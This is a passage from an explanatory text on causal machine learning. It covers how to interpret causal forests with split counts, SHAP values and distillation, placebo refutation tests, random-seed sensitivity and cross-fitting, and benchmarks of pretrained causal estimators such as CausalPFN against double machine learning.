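Rehill and Biddle tried most of these summaries in a study of how much a bachelor's degree raises income. They used data on 7,874 people from the Household, Income and Labour Dynamics in Australia survey, comparing those who had a bachelor's degree with those who had finished high school and gone no further. They averaged each person's income over three yearly waves.

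The researchers kept 33 of the survey's 6,993 possible controls. These 33 all predated the degree and included date of birth, sex, country of birth and many details of the parents' schooling and work. The researchers replaced missing values with the median and treated the numerical codes for countries and occupations as if their order meant something. They meant the study to demonstrate the methods, and they acknowledge that adjusting for covariates is not the ideal way to estimate this effect.

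A forest of 50,000 trees estimated the average effect of a degree at $20,455, with a standard error of $2,001. The summaries only partly agree on how the effect varies.

**Split counts.** Date of birth came first with 23.4% of the weighted splits, followed by the father's occupational status with 13.1%. The top ten covariates accounted for 76%. But the list contains six codings of the mother's occupation, which total 25.9% and would have come first if counted as one covariate. Six codings of the father's occupation add up to another 20.1%. Sex was only 19th, with 1.5%. Rehill and Biddle did not calculate the variance-based measures because refitting such a large forest many times would have taken too much computing.

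**SHAP values.** Rehill and Biddle switched to EconML, a Python package, because they found no good way to calculate SHAP values in grf. They also cut the forest to 1,000 trees to save time. Age was again the most important covariate, with younger people gaining less from a degree. Men gained more than women, and people whose fathers had high-status jobs gained less than others. Rehill and Biddle found the whole-sample plot overwhelming beyond these broad patterns, so they also drew plots for three individuals. These are easier to follow, but a reader can't tell from three people what is typical.

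In the best linear projection, only one of the nine coefficients was statistically significant, the one for date of birth, at −0.558 with a standard error of 0.251. Rehill and Biddle count dates from 1 January 1970, and the figure makes sense only if the unit is a day. The gain from a degree is then about $204 smaller for each year later a person was born. The p-value is about 0.03. Even if none of the covariates mattered, nine independent coefficients would have a 21% chance of producing at least one p-value that low.

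The coefficient on the father's occupational status was positive, at $12 for each point on a scale from 0 to 100, whereas the SHAP plot had suggested that high status reduced the gain. The standard error was $105 per point, so the projection is too imprecise to show whether the relationship is positive or negative. The relationship might also be curved, in which case a straight line could miss it. Anyone planning to report the SHAP pattern as a finding about social mobility should probably wait for better evidence.

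The result for date of birth also has more than one possible explanation. Older graduates may have had more time to benefit from their degrees. Alternatively, as Rehill and Biddle suggest, rising levels of education may mean that young graduates compete with other graduates, while older ones entered their professions when degrees were rarer. Today's young graduates will catch up if the first explanation is right, but they may not if the second is.

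Rehill and Biddle measured how much the estimates from smaller forests, and from a single tree, differed from those of the full forest. For the single tree, the average difference was 107% of the full forest's estimate. This may be a serious failure, but an average of percentages depends heavily on people whose estimated effect is close to zero. For example, a difference of $10,000 is 50% of an estimated effect of $20,000 but 1,000% of an estimated effect of $1,000.

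They had more success with distillation, which trains a simple model to imitate a complicated one. The tree learns to predict the forest's estimates instead of learning from the original data, which are much noisier. The distilled tree came closer to the full forest than a forest of 100 trees did, though not as close as one of 1,000, which is impressive for a model a person can read. Rehill develops the method further in his thesis and applies it to a cash transfer scheme in Morocco.

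The test measures only how closely the tree matches the forest. Rehill and Biddle argue that a larger forest should be more accurate, so a tree that matches it well should also be close to the truth. This is reasonable for random error from having too few trees, but not for bias that all the trees share, such as bias from a missing confounder. The distilled tree will reproduce that bias in a form that is easier to believe.

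There were some warning signs about the forest itself. When Rehill and Biddle shuffled who had a degree, so that the true effect was zero, the estimated average effect was $2,971 with a standard error of $2,185. When they shuffled incomes instead, it was $413 with a standard error of $1,792. Neither figure is significantly different from zero. With shuffled incomes, however, the estimated effects for individuals were still related to whether they really had a degree. Rehill and Biddle take this as a possible sign that the analysis had not identified the effect. But shuffled incomes can't be confounded with anything, so a fault in the estimation seems more likely.

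Overlap was also poor at the low end, where a large share of people had propensity scores so low that no one in the other group had a similar score. The forest has to extrapolate for these people. A SHAP plot for one of them would look as precise as any other because SHAP takes the estimate as given. Rehill and Biddle suggest trimming the sample as a check.

### Whether SHAP is valid for a causal forest

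Rehill and Biddle leave open whether SHAP values are appropriate for a causal forest. They report that the maintainers of grf had doubts because the forest's trees only supply the weights for an estimate and don't make predictions of their own.

The doubt seems justified for one way of calculating SHAP values, but not for SHAP values in general. Their definition requires only a function that returns an estimate for any profile, and a causal forest is such a function, however it computes the estimate. But TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for forests, calculates the values for each tree and adds them up, which is correct only if the forest's prediction is a sum or average of the trees' predictions.

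The ten-tree forest that weighted Anna, Ben, Carla and Dev shows the difference. Running the regression separately in each leaf, with a constant, gives an effect of $3,000 in four trees, $2,500 in three and $1,500 in three. These average $2,400, while the forest's estimate is about $2,417. The gap is tiny here but can be larger. A leaf in which nobody took the course gives no estimate, but the people in it still count towards the forest's weights.

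Slower algorithms avoid the problem by treating the forest as a single function. R-bloggers' *Explaining a Causal Forest* (2024) applied one of them, Kernel SHAP, directly to a grf forest, which took 13 minutes. So analysts don't strictly need other software, though a forest of 50,000 trees with 33 covariates would take far longer.

A correctly calculated SHAP value can still mislead. If the estimates vary only by chance, SHAP will divide that noise among the covariates just as it would divide a real difference. Correlated covariates cause another problem, because many versions of SHAP measure a covariate's contribution by changing it while holding others fixed. With six codings of the mother's occupation, this can create a mother who is a doctor in one column and a cleaner in another. The forest will return an estimate for her child even though no such person was in the data. Hines and colleagues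 note that researchers still disagree about how to define SHAP values and interpret them causally.

### Bad controls that the effect forest does not split on

Rehill and Biddle also recommend using SHAP and variable importance to catch bad controls. They argue that a variable can cause substantial bias only if the forest splits on it, so it should appear in the importance ranking. But a causal forest analysis involves fitting at least three models, for the outcome, the treatment and the effect, and the ranking covers only the effect model.

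The caseworker's rating is a counterexample. Adjusting for it in the nuisance models cut the estimated effect of the course from $1,000 to $500, and the adjusted estimate is the same at every rating. (This holds exactly if drive and the error in the rating are normally distributed.) The effect forest will therefore split on the rating only by chance. The rating will rank among the irrelevant covariates, and its SHAP values will be close to zero, even though adjusting for it halved every estimate.

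The analyst could even leave the rating out of the effect forest, since grf accepts different covariates for different models. The rating's importance would then be exactly zero, and the estimates would still be $500.

Bénard and Josse found the same limitation with an ordinary confounder. In their second simulation, one covariate affected both the treatment and the outcome but not the size of the treatment effect. Its split count was 0.03, the same as for four covariates that affected nothing. A causal forest should behave this way, because the nuisance models had already removed the confounder's influence, but it means the ranking contains no information about what those models did.

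Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026) explain in *ConfoundingSHAP* why SHAP has the same limitation. If a confounder raises outcomes equally with and without the treatment, its contributions cancel out of the effect. The method they propose adjusts the gap between treated and untreated people for each possible set of covariates, and compares each result with the effect after adjusting for all the covariates. It then divides the confounding among the covariates so that their shares add up to the total bias of the unadjusted comparison.

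This would draw attention to the caseworker's rating, though for the wrong reason. The simple comparison was correct, because a lottery decided who took the course. But the method assumes that adjusting for everything gives the right answer, so it would report that the rating made the simple comparison $500 too high. If she knew about the lottery, an analyst would notice that there should have been no confounding to explain. Otherwise, she might be reassured that she had adjusted for an important confounder.

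Rehill and Biddle's argument does hold for a variable that enters only the effect forest, because it can do harm only through splits. They suggest using some variables this way, such as the number of children a person later had, which can't be a control but might help the forest discover that motherhood reduces the return to a degree. (They left it out of their own study because EconML requires the same covariates throughout.) The suggestion is riskier than they allow. A forest that splits on the number of children compares graduates and non-graduates with equally large families, and a degree may itself affect how many children people have. If the variable ranked highly, the analyst could not tell from the ranking whether she had found a real difference or created a bias.

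The caseworker's rating would rank highly in the treatment and outcome models instead, but so would a good control such as past earnings.

### Tests of explanation methods

Researchers can test explanations of effect models on simulated data, where they decide which covariates change the effect. *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability* (2022) was an early benchmark of this kind. Medical researchers distinguish prognostic covariates, which predict how a patient will fare, from predictive ones, which predict how much the patient will benefit from a treatment, so they are particularly interested in such tests.

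Georgiades (2026), in *CAS*, compared a SHAP ranking of the covariates that predict the outcome with his own ranking of those that modify the effect, using the 401(k) data and the Pennsylvania experiment with bonuses for unemployed people. The rankings differed materially in both datasets. In Pennsylvania, having exactly one dependent ranked 13th for predicting how long people stayed unemployed but second for modifying the effect of the bonus. Nobody knows the true ranking in either dataset, so the comparison doesn't establish that his is correct. But it shows that an analyst who runs SHAP on the outcome model, perhaps because the software makes that easier, will be answering a different question from which covariates modify the effect.

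Covariate importance is also hard to compare across different kinds of effect model. *Evaluation of machine-learning models to measure individualized treatment effects* (2025) applied several models to data on cancer patients and used a different importance measure for each, such as coefficients for a regression and SHAP values for neural networks. These measures have no common scale, so the evaluation could compare only the covariates' rankings. A covariate might rank first in two models while accounting for most of the variation in one and very little in the other.

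*Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) simulated 500 datasets with 30 covariates and a treatment effect that was the same for everybody, so an unbiased method would have ranked each covariate first about 3% of the time. SHAP values from a random forest ranked some of the continuous covariates first about 15% of the time, and the categorical ones least often. The forest is biased toward continuous covariates because it has many more places to split them, and the SHAP values reflect that bias.

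In the Australian study, date of birth ranked first by both split count and SHAP value. The two rankings may agree partly because forests tend to split on variables with many possible values, and date of birth can take thousands while sex has two. The linear projection gives date of birth a single coefficient however many values it has, so that coefficient's modest p-value of 0.03 is better evidence about age than the agreement between the rankings.

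## Rerunning the analysis with placebo data, new seeds and other choices

Outcome weights, importance rankings and SHAP plots describe a single run of an analysis. Someone has to rerun the procedure to find out what it would return with altered data, different random seeds or another analyst's choices. Most of these reruns need only the original data and code, so either the analyst or a reviewer can do them.

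### Refutation tests

In a refutation test, the analyst alters the data so that she knows the right answer, and then checks whether the procedure finds it.

| Alteration | Expected result | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle who took the treatment | An effect close to zero | Standard errors that are too small; a forest that finds variation in pure noise | Confounding; bad controls; mistakes that multiply the effect |
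| Shuffle the outcomes | An effect close to zero | Outcome weights that do not cancel out | The same |
| Add a random covariate | Almost no change | Learners that react to noise | Confounding; bad controls; mistakes in the formula |
| Plant a known effect | The planted effect | Mistakes in the formula; in fully simulated data, poor adjustment and intervals that are too narrow | Any problem that the analyst did not build into the data |

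Shuffling the treatment randomly reassigns treatment status among the people in the data. As Rehill and Biddle explain, this keeps the variable's distribution but makes it independent of everything else. It therefore removes the confounding along with the effect. If an analyst shuffles the "trained" label among the supported-work trainees and the men from the Current Population Survey, the two new groups will have similar past earnings. A plain comparison of means, the worst method in the study, will then pass the test because it will give zero on average instead of −$8,497.

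Rehill and Biddle nevertheless describe refutation tests as tests of a model's causal assumptions. They also judge the outcome model by shuffling the treatment, and the treatment model by shuffling the outcome. In an earlier version of the Australian study, shuffling the outcomes gave an average effect of −$716 with a standard error of $535, and they concluded that the treatment model was performing less well. But chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 18% of the time.

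The reasoning behind this use of the tests is also doubtful. In the earlier example where X² affected both treatment and outcome, a lasso that used only X estimated the effect as 1.67 instead of 1. That lasso would still pass both tests, because shuffling either the treatment or the outcome removes any relationship between them, which leaves their residuals uncorrelated however bad the nuisance models are.

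Shuffling is a better test of standard errors. If an analyst shuffles the treatment 200 times, about 10 of the runs should give an effect that is significant at the 5% level, and anything from 4 to 16 is unremarkable. If 40 are significant, the margins of error are too narrow. But she has to shuffle the treatment in the way it was assigned. If whole towns received the course, she should shuffle towns, because shuffling individuals would hide the similarity between neighbours that makes the standard error in the real analysis too small. The placebo runs also show how widely a causal forest's estimates range when there is no effect, and the analyst can compare this with the range in the real analysis.

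Shuffling the outcome can reveal a fault in the outcome weights. Suppose the treated weights sum to 1.05, the untreated weights sum to −1, and average earnings are $20,000. If the weights don't depend on the outcomes, the estimate will average 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000, even though the shuffled earnings are unrelated to the course.

Adding a random covariate is the weakest of the four tests. In a least squares regression on 10,000 people, an irrelevant covariate typically moves the treatment coefficient by about a hundredth of its standard error. A forest's estimate may move more, because the extra column also changes the random choices that build the trees. The analyst should therefore compare the change with the one a new seed produces. A random covariate is more useful for judging importance rankings. In the Australian study, for example, a shuffled copy of date of birth would have the same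 values as the original but couldn't modify the effect, so its score would roughly show how much of the original's high score is an artefact.

The simplest way to plant a known effect in the data is to add $1,000 to every trainee's recorded earnings, which should raise the estimate by $1,000. With the misprinted doubly robust formula, the estimate would rise by $2,000 instead. This test does not detect confounding, because the supported-work comparison would also rise by the correct $1,000, from −$8,497 to −$7,497.

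A more demanding version keeps the real covariates and treatment but simulates the outcomes from a formula the analyst writes, so she knows the true effect. Unlike shuffling, this preserves the link between covariates and treatment, and she can see whether the nuisance models remove the confounding she has put in. If she repeats the simulation with fresh noise, she can also count how many of the 95% intervals contain the true effect. But the result depends on her formula. If she makes earnings linear in X, the lasso that failed with X² will do well.

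None of these tests can detect an unrecorded confounder in the real data. To detect one, the analyst has to keep the real treatment and estimate its effect on an outcome it can't have changed, as Imbens and Xu did with earnings from before the course.

### Testing behaviour without understanding it

Rehill and Biddle suggest that refutation tests are "a kind of narrow causal AI algorithmic transparency tool". This fits their broad definition of transparency. If an analyst finds that 40 of 200 placebo runs give significant results, she learns something about the procedure that she could not learn from any one fitted model.

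One might object that she has learned how the procedure behaves but not why, since somebody who knew nothing about double machine learning could run the same test and get the same count. Rehill and Biddle partly concede this when they say that a test can refute an analysis without giving a good idea of how to fix it.

The objection seems largely right, because even interpreting the result correctly takes some theory. For example, a shuffled outcome doesn't test the treatment model, but seeing this requires working out what shuffling does to the residuals. The tests provide evidence about an algorithm, and people who already understand the algorithm can make much better use of them.

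Rehill and Biddle expect the tests to help analysts more than outside critics, since analysts should ideally run them before anybody uses the results. But the tests may be more useful to critics than this suggests. A critic with the data and code can run 200 shuffles without understanding the theory of causal forests, and the analyst would find a bad result hard to dismiss.

### How much the random seed matters

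A computer generates random numbers from a starting value called the seed. Rerunning an analysis with the same seed reproduces the estimate, but changing the seed can change the estimate even when the data stay the same. *Pseudo-random Number Generator Influences on Average Treatment Effect Estimates Obtained with Machine Learning* (Naimi, Yu and Bodnar, 2024) lists three places where random numbers enter the analysis. Some learners, including random forests and neural networks, use them internally. A super learner, which combines several learners according to how well each predicts held-out data, uses them to choose the held-out groups. Cross-fitting uses them to divide people into folds.

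One study estimated how a diet rich in fruit and vegetables around the time of conception affects the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. It used 5,000 different random seeds to analyse data on 10,038 American women. With a super learner that combined six learners, the median estimate was 19 fewer cases per 1,000 women, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 1 case per 1,000. But one seed gave a p-value of 0.022, another gave 0.052, and a third gave 0.922, with an estimate of 2 extra cases per 1,000.

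The estimates varied much more when the super learner contained only random forests and neural networks. The median fell to 9 fewer cases, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 13 cases. For 293 of the 5,000 seeds, the estimated difference in risk was more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The medians and spreads exclude these estimates. Naimi and colleagues allowed propensity scores as low as 0.001, so one woman could move the estimate by up to 10 percentage points, which may partly explain these results. A larger sample didn't help either, since the same super learner's estimates varied less in a random tenth of the data.

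In *Don't Let Your Analysis Go to Seed*, Schader, Song and colleagues (2024) simulated one dataset of 200 people in which the treatment had no effect, then analysed it with 1,000 seeds. The 95% confidence interval included zero for 85% of the seeds, was entirely above zero for 14.9%, and was entirely below zero for one seed. An analyst who tried five seeds and reported any significant result would have had a 56% chance of reporting an effect that did not exist.

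If the analyst publishes the seed, others can reproduce the estimate, but they can't tell whether the analyst tried other seeds first. They also can't learn how much the estimate depends on the seed by understanding the algorithm or reading the fitted models.

### Averaging over seeds

The usual remedy is to repeat the analysis with many seeds and average the estimates. Schader and colleagues tested this by simulating 200 datasets for each of several designs and analysing each dataset 150 times. With 100 people, a super learner and two-fold cross-fitting, 73 of the 200 datasets produced at least two confidence intervals that did not overlap. With 500 people, 5 datasets did. Averaging over five seeds eliminated all of these conflicts.

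Making statistical significance consistent across seeds took more reruns. With 100 people and no cross-fitting, whether the result was significant depended on the seed in 24% of the datasets, and averaging over 40 seeds reduced this to 4%. Schader and colleagues suggest 20 seeds as a rule of thumb for an average effect, and more when the sample is small or the analyst uses cross-fitting.

Averaging over seeds can also hide a real effect. In the smallest cross-fitted samples, the treatment raised the probability of the outcome by 8.4 percentage points. The test detected this effect in 8.5% of datasets with one seed and in none with 80 seeds. Schader and colleagues suspect that an occasional seed gives an extreme standard error, which then dominates the average.

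They also compared two drug regimens in 94 patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis. One outcome was whether a patient's sputum was free of the bacteria after six months. A single seed gave a p-value of 0.035 for this outcome, but averages over five or more seeds all gave p-values above 0.05. For the other outcome, successful treatment, the estimated difference settled at about 0.8, with a 95% interval from −0.63 to 2.31. A difference between two probabilities can't be greater than 1, so this estimate carried almost no information, even though the reruns largely agreed on it.

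How many seeds are enough? Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, point out that earlier advice never settles this. They call a procedure stable if two seeds give results that differ by ε or more with a probability of at most δ. Their method is a form of bagging, which trains a learner on many random subsamples and averages the predictions. For outcomes between 0 and 1, they prove that any learner becomes stable if the number of subsamples is at least

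(log(2k/δ) / ε²) × (4v² + 2ε/3)

where k is the number of people whose outcomes it predicts and v² is the variance of a single model's prediction across subsamples and seeds. This variance can't exceed 1/4. For one person, with ε and δ both set to 0.1, the worst case is therefore

(log 20 / 0.01) × (1 + 0.067) ≈ 320

In a test with a small neural network, pairs of seeds gave predictions more than 0.1 apart 75% of the time without bagging, but never with 320 subsamples.

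To remove the randomness of the folds as well, Williams and Schuler predict each person's treatment and outcome by averaging the models whose subsamples left that person out. They keep adding subsamples until the estimated effect is stable enough. They tested the procedure on 100 simulated people with 1,000 seeds, aiming for estimates to differ by more than 0.01 in at most 1% of pairs of seeds. The estimates differed by that much in 1.04% of pairs, compared with 90.5% under ordinary two-fold cross-fitting. The procedure took about 20 seconds.

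The comparison with averaging is harder to interpret. Williams and Schuler report that averaging over 80 seeds left the figure for two folds almost unchanged, at 90.35%. But the average of 80 independent runs should vary only about a ninth as much as a single run, which would reduce the figure to roughly 29% if the estimates were normally distributed. The 80 runs possibly shared the same folds and differed only in the randomness of the forests. If so, the result is a reason not to average without drawing new folds, but it is little evidence about averaging with new folds. The theorems also concern agreement between seeds, not whether a confidence interval contains the true effect.

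### Medians and many splits

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues recommend the median for repeated cross-fitting because an extreme split barely affects it. Suppose five splits give estimates of $900, $950, $1,000, $1,100 and $2,000, each with a standard error of $400. The mean is $1,190 and the median is $1,000. To get the standard error, they square each split's standard error, add the squared distance between that split's estimate and the median estimate, and take the square root of the median of these sums. The result here is $412, slightly more than $400 because the estimates differ across splits.

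How the data are split matters even more when the analyst checks predicted effects on a separate part of the data. Chernozhukov, Mert Demirer, Esther Duflo and Iván Fernández-Val developed a method for randomised experiments that repeats the split 250 times. Each split gives a confidence interval for the average effect in a group, such as the fifth of people with the highest predicted effects. The final interval runs from the median of the lower limits to the median of the upper limits.

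Imai and Li (2025), in *Comment on "Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments"*, praise the method but object to the computing it requires. Their alternative divides the data into folds only once, uses each fold in turn to check a model trained on the others, and averages the results. With L folds, the variance of the average is

variance of one fold's estimate − ((L − 1)/L) × expected variance among the folds' estimates

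If the estimates from five folds were independent, the two variances would be equal and the average would have a fifth of the variance of a single fold's estimate. If the estimates tend to rise and fall together, the variance among them is smaller, so the formula subtracts less.

Imai and Li compared the methods on 1,000 simulated datasets for each of several designs, with 100, 500 or 2,500 people. The 250-split intervals contained the true effect almost 100% of the time, more than the intended 95%, and took about 40 times as much computing as the single-division intervals. The single-division intervals also contained it more often than intended, but by a smaller margin. They were generally shorter too, although the lengths were similar in large samples when the 250-split method used an extra model of the baseline outcome. Imai and Li think the excess coverage comes from an inequality in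 the proof that allows for the worst case.

Their comparison used only the lasso, because more complex learners would have taken too long to fit 250 times, and it favours the method they invented. The two methods also solve somewhat different problems. An interval from a single split can correctly account for the randomness of splitting and still change when someone picks another seed. A reader who wants two analysts with the same data to report the same interval still has a reason to prefer many splits.

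### Tuning and the choice of learner

Tuning means choosing a learner's settings, such as the depth of its trees or the strength of its penalty. Small changes to these settings can matter a lot, as the example with one covariate and a true effect of 1 shows. Suppose there are 10,000 people, and the penalty shrinks the slopes in both nuisance models by the same proportion.

| Shrinkage | Out-of-sample R² for the treatment | Bias | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
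|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0 | 95% |
| 5% | 0.499 | 0.002 | 94% |
| 10% | 0.495 | 0.010 | 83% |
| 20% | 0.480 | 0.038 | 3% |

The R² falls by only 0.02, but the confidence interval goes from reliable to almost always wrong. An analyst should therefore try several penalties and check whether the estimate changes, even if they all predict about equally well.

Schader and colleagues' results show that cross-fitting involves a similar choice. With 100 people, two-fold cross-fitting raised the share of intervals that contained the true effect from 85% to 96.5%, but the estimates varied four times as much, probably because each nuisance model was fitted to only 50 people. With 1,000 people, the share rose from 90% to 93%, and the estimates varied only about a fifth more.

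Averaging estimates from several splits doesn't compensate for poor learners. *Causal Machine Learning Methods and Use of Cross-Fitting* (2025) tested this in simulations with 200 and 2,000 people. When the super learner used a reduced set of learners, the combined estimates had more biased standard errors than estimates from a single split, and their intervals contained the true effect less often. Naimi and colleagues also found that the choice of learners mattered. When they removed four of their six learners, the median estimate halved and became far less stable. The true effect in that cohort is unknown, so the comparison shows that the estimate is sensitive to the learners, but not which estimate is better.

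### When many teams analyse the same question

All these reruns start from one cleaned dataset, so they can't measure how much the results depend on who cleaned it. Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Hidden Researcher Decisions in Applied Microeconomics*, gave several researchers the same data and the same causal questions, without telling them what the others were doing. Clancy, in *One study many results*, explains that seven teams worked on two questions that leading economics journals had already published answers to. No two teams ended up with the same sample size for either question. The standard deviation of their estimates was three to four times the average standard error they reported, so the reported standard errors covered only a small part of the real uncertainty.

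*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Portner and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, tried to separate the sources of disagreement by having 146 teams estimate the effect of one policy three times. The first time, the teams had few constraints, and the middle half of their estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. The second time, they had to follow a shared research design, but the span grew to 4.0 points, largely because teams did not follow the instructions exactly. The third time, they also received pre-cleaned data, and the span fell to 2.4 points.

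Common data therefore removed about 40% of the spread that remained under a common design. This is only a rough measure of the effect of data preparation, because every team did the tasks in the same order and may have learned from the earlier rounds. More than half of the spread remained even when the teams had the same data and design. Neither study was designed to test causal machine learning, which automates some choices of equation but leaves the analyst to decide whom to include, how to define the treatment and how to handle missing values. A written design also seems a weak safeguard unless somebody checks that the code follows it.

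### A protocol for rerunning an analysis

The evidence suggests the following order of work. The particular numbers are matters of judgement.

Before estimating the effect:

1. Write down the effect sought, the population, the covariates and the rules for cleaning the data, and put the rules into code.
2. List the learners, the range of settings for each, the number of folds and the treatment of extreme propensity scores. Choose among learners by how well they predict treatment and outcome in held-out data.
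3. Fix a list of seeds, a way of combining the results and a tolerance. If the estimates vary between seeds by half a standard error, the mean of 25 runs will vary by a tenth of one, while a median needs about 40 runs.
4. Run the full procedure on simulated outcomes with a planted effect, using the real covariates and treatment. Correct any mistakes now, while they can't influence the answer.

Then rerun the real analysis:

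5. Use every seed on the list, and draw new folds each time. If the combined estimate is not within the tolerance, add more seeds by a rule set in advance.
6. Shuffle the treatment about 200 times, by person or by town depending on how people came to be treated, and count the significant results.
7. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable learners, settings and cleaning rules. For an important decision, have a second person prepare the data from the raw files without seeing the first person's code.

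In the report:

8. Give the combined estimate with its standard error, the range across seeds and the share of seeds that gave a significant result.
9. Show the range across learners and cleaning rules separately, because averaging over seeds can't reduce it.
10. Publish the code, the seeds and every failed test, and say which decisions changed after somebody had seen an estimate.

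## Pretrained estimators and AI analysts

In all the analyses described so far, a person chose the estimator and a computer ran it. Researchers have begun to use trained neural networks to make that choice. Some of these networks are trained on simulated datasets to estimate a causal effect from a new dataset in one pass. AI agents, which are language models that write and run code, choose the covariates and the method and report an estimate. In both cases, part of the fitting algorithm is itself a fitted model, so understanding the algorithm requires understanding a large network.

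### Training a network to estimate effects

Bynum, Puli and colleagues (2025), in *Black Box Causal Inference*, replace the design of an estimator with a training loop:

1. Draw a simulated world from a prior, a probability distribution over worlds that the developers choose. Each world is a set of equations that say how every variable depends on its causes and on chance.
2. Run the equations to produce a dataset of covariates, treatments and outcomes, like one an analyst might receive.
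3. Run them again with everybody treated and with nobody treated, and record the true effect.
4. Show the network only the dataset, compare its answer with the true effect, and adjust its parameters to reduce the error.

After many repetitions the developers freeze the parameters. A user then enters a whole dataset, much as she might paste a document into a chatbot, and gets an estimate without any further training. Because the loop minimises the average squared error, it pushes the network towards

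answer = E[effect | data]

This is the average effect across all the simulated worlds that could have produced the data, with more weight on the more probable worlds.

Three more general networks followed in mid-2025. In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) trained a prior-data fitted network (PFN) to predict outcomes under an intervention. Training took 48 hours on one graphics card. In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) trained theirs to predict the average outcome with and without the treatment for each covariate profile. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) introduced CausalFM, which has separate versions for different identification strategies, such as adjusting for recorded confounders or using an instrument.

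### One network as algorithm and model

CausalPFN has about 19 million parameters, none of them fitted to the user's data. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) reports that it took about 0.03 seconds on a dataset of about 750 people. The network is a fitting algorithm because it takes data and returns an estimate. It is also a fitted model because it was trained by gradient descent on simulated data. Given a dataset, it is the effect model too, because it returns an effect for any profile the user asks about.

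Lipton's stricter questions are now easy to answer, but the answers don't help anyone. The frozen network doesn't search for a solution, so it can't fail to converge, and the same data give the same point estimate. But an economist who knows least squares can work out that the jobseeker regression gives city people 74% of the weight, and can't derive anything like that from the network's 19 million parameters. Robertson and colleagues think Do-PFN may first infer the causal structure and then adjust for the right variables, but they leave testing this to future research on the network's inner workings.

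### What the prior and the theorems establish

The prior can still be inspected. To build one training dataset for CausalPFN, the software takes a real or synthetic table and uses some columns as covariates. It relabels two other columns as the average outcomes with and without the treatment. It then generates a random function that maps the covariates to a probability of treatment strictly between zero and one. Unconfoundedness and overlap therefore hold in every training dataset.

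In their consistency theorem, Balazadeh and colleagues prove that the ideal answer under such a prior approaches the truth as the data grow, for almost every world in the prior, if and only if the prior is identifiable. A prior is identifiable if any two worlds that produce the same data also have the same effects.

The same data could come from a world where the caseworker's rating follows the course and the course adds $1,000, or from one where the rating comes first and the course adds $500. If the prior makes the two worlds equally probable, the ideal answer is $750, and more data will never improve it. That answer is off by $250 in either world, and Bynum and colleagues would count the $250 as identification error.

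CausalPFN's prior excludes the world in which the rating follows the course, because treatments in the prior never affect covariates. An ideal network with this prior would estimate $500. If the rating did follow the course, the network would give a wrong estimate with high confidence. This would not violate the theorem, which covers only worlds in the prior. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, mentions a recent method for filtering out covariates that the treatment affects.

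Do-PFN's prior includes causal models that the data can't distinguish, and its developers hope the network will report more uncertainty in those cases. *Use What You Know* (2026) lets the analyst supply whatever part of the causal graph she knows. On 30,000 simulated datasets, its networks did only slightly better than CausalPFN when adjusting for every covariate was correct. When that adjustment was incorrect, the improvement was more than 22 standard errors, which rules out chance but doesn't show how large the improvement was in practice.

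A prior can also include the right world but give it too little probability. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, drew 512 datasets from each of several priors and found that the amount of confounding was concentrated around zero. A network with such a prior shifts its estimate towards the simple difference between treated and untreated people. Suppose confounding is estimated from the data to account for $1,000 of the gap in earnings, with a standard error of $500, and that confounding in the training worlds has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $500. If both distributions are normal, the ideal answer under this prior removes only $500 of the confounding.

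In this simple case, more data would soon overwhelm the prior. Melnychuk and colleagues explain that in flexible models the bias can shrink more slowly than the sampling error, or not at all. To fix this, they add the correction terms of the doubly robust score. These terms require two nuisance models, and no causal network supplied both, so they used TabPFN, a general-purpose prediction network. The correction restores the guarantee only if the nuisance models are accurate enough, and it relies on a formula that statisticians derived by hand.

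### Benchmarks against double machine learning and causal forests

Stith and colleagues compared the networks with older methods on data about LaLonde's trainees and survey men, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true effects. The data included all the confounders.

| Method | Typical CATE error, CPS | Typical CATE error, PSID | ATE error, CPS | ATE error, PSID | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
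| CausalPFN | $8,970 | $14,000 | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | $11,960 | $20,200 | 88% | 89% | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | $12,340 | $22,270 | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| Separate outcome models for treated and untreated | $9,040 | $13,650 | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |
| Double machine learning | $9,960 | $15,450 | 34% | 29% | 30 minutes |
| Doubly robust learner with a causal forest | $13,450 | $24,090 | 89% | 64% | 30 minutes |
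| Inverse propensity weighting | – | – | 15% | 8% | – |

CausalPFN did better than double machine learning on every measure, and much better than the causal forest. It did about as well as a pair of well-tuned outcome models, but was less accurate than plain propensity weighting for average effects. The difference in speed is partly because the researchers chose to allow 15 minutes to tune each nuisance model. Cresswell is one of CausalPFN's developers, so this isn't an independent test.

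The developers' own results are similar. Across 310 datasets, CausalPFN had the best average rank for CATEs. On simulated outcomes from an infant health programme, its typical error was 0.58, compared with 3.67 for the grf forest. For average effects, propensity weighting and separate outcome models ranked very slightly higher than CausalPFN.

Do-PFN's measured performance depends heavily on who chose the test. Robertson and colleagues found that it clearly beat double machine learning in six case studies, but they generated those datasets in much the same way as the training data. In the table, it recovers only about a ninth of the average effect. Stith and colleagues found nearly identical errors in both samples and concluded that Do-PFN and CausalFM systematically shrink effect estimates towards zero.

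Bynum and colleagues also tested their network on the kind of data it had trained on, with true effects between −1 and 1. With 100 people, its typical error was 0.28, compared with 0.41 for double machine learning with random forests. With 1,000 people, double machine learning had the smaller error, at 0.20 compared with the network's 0.25. The network had an advantage in the small samples because it had learned the possible range of effects, which double machine learning had not.

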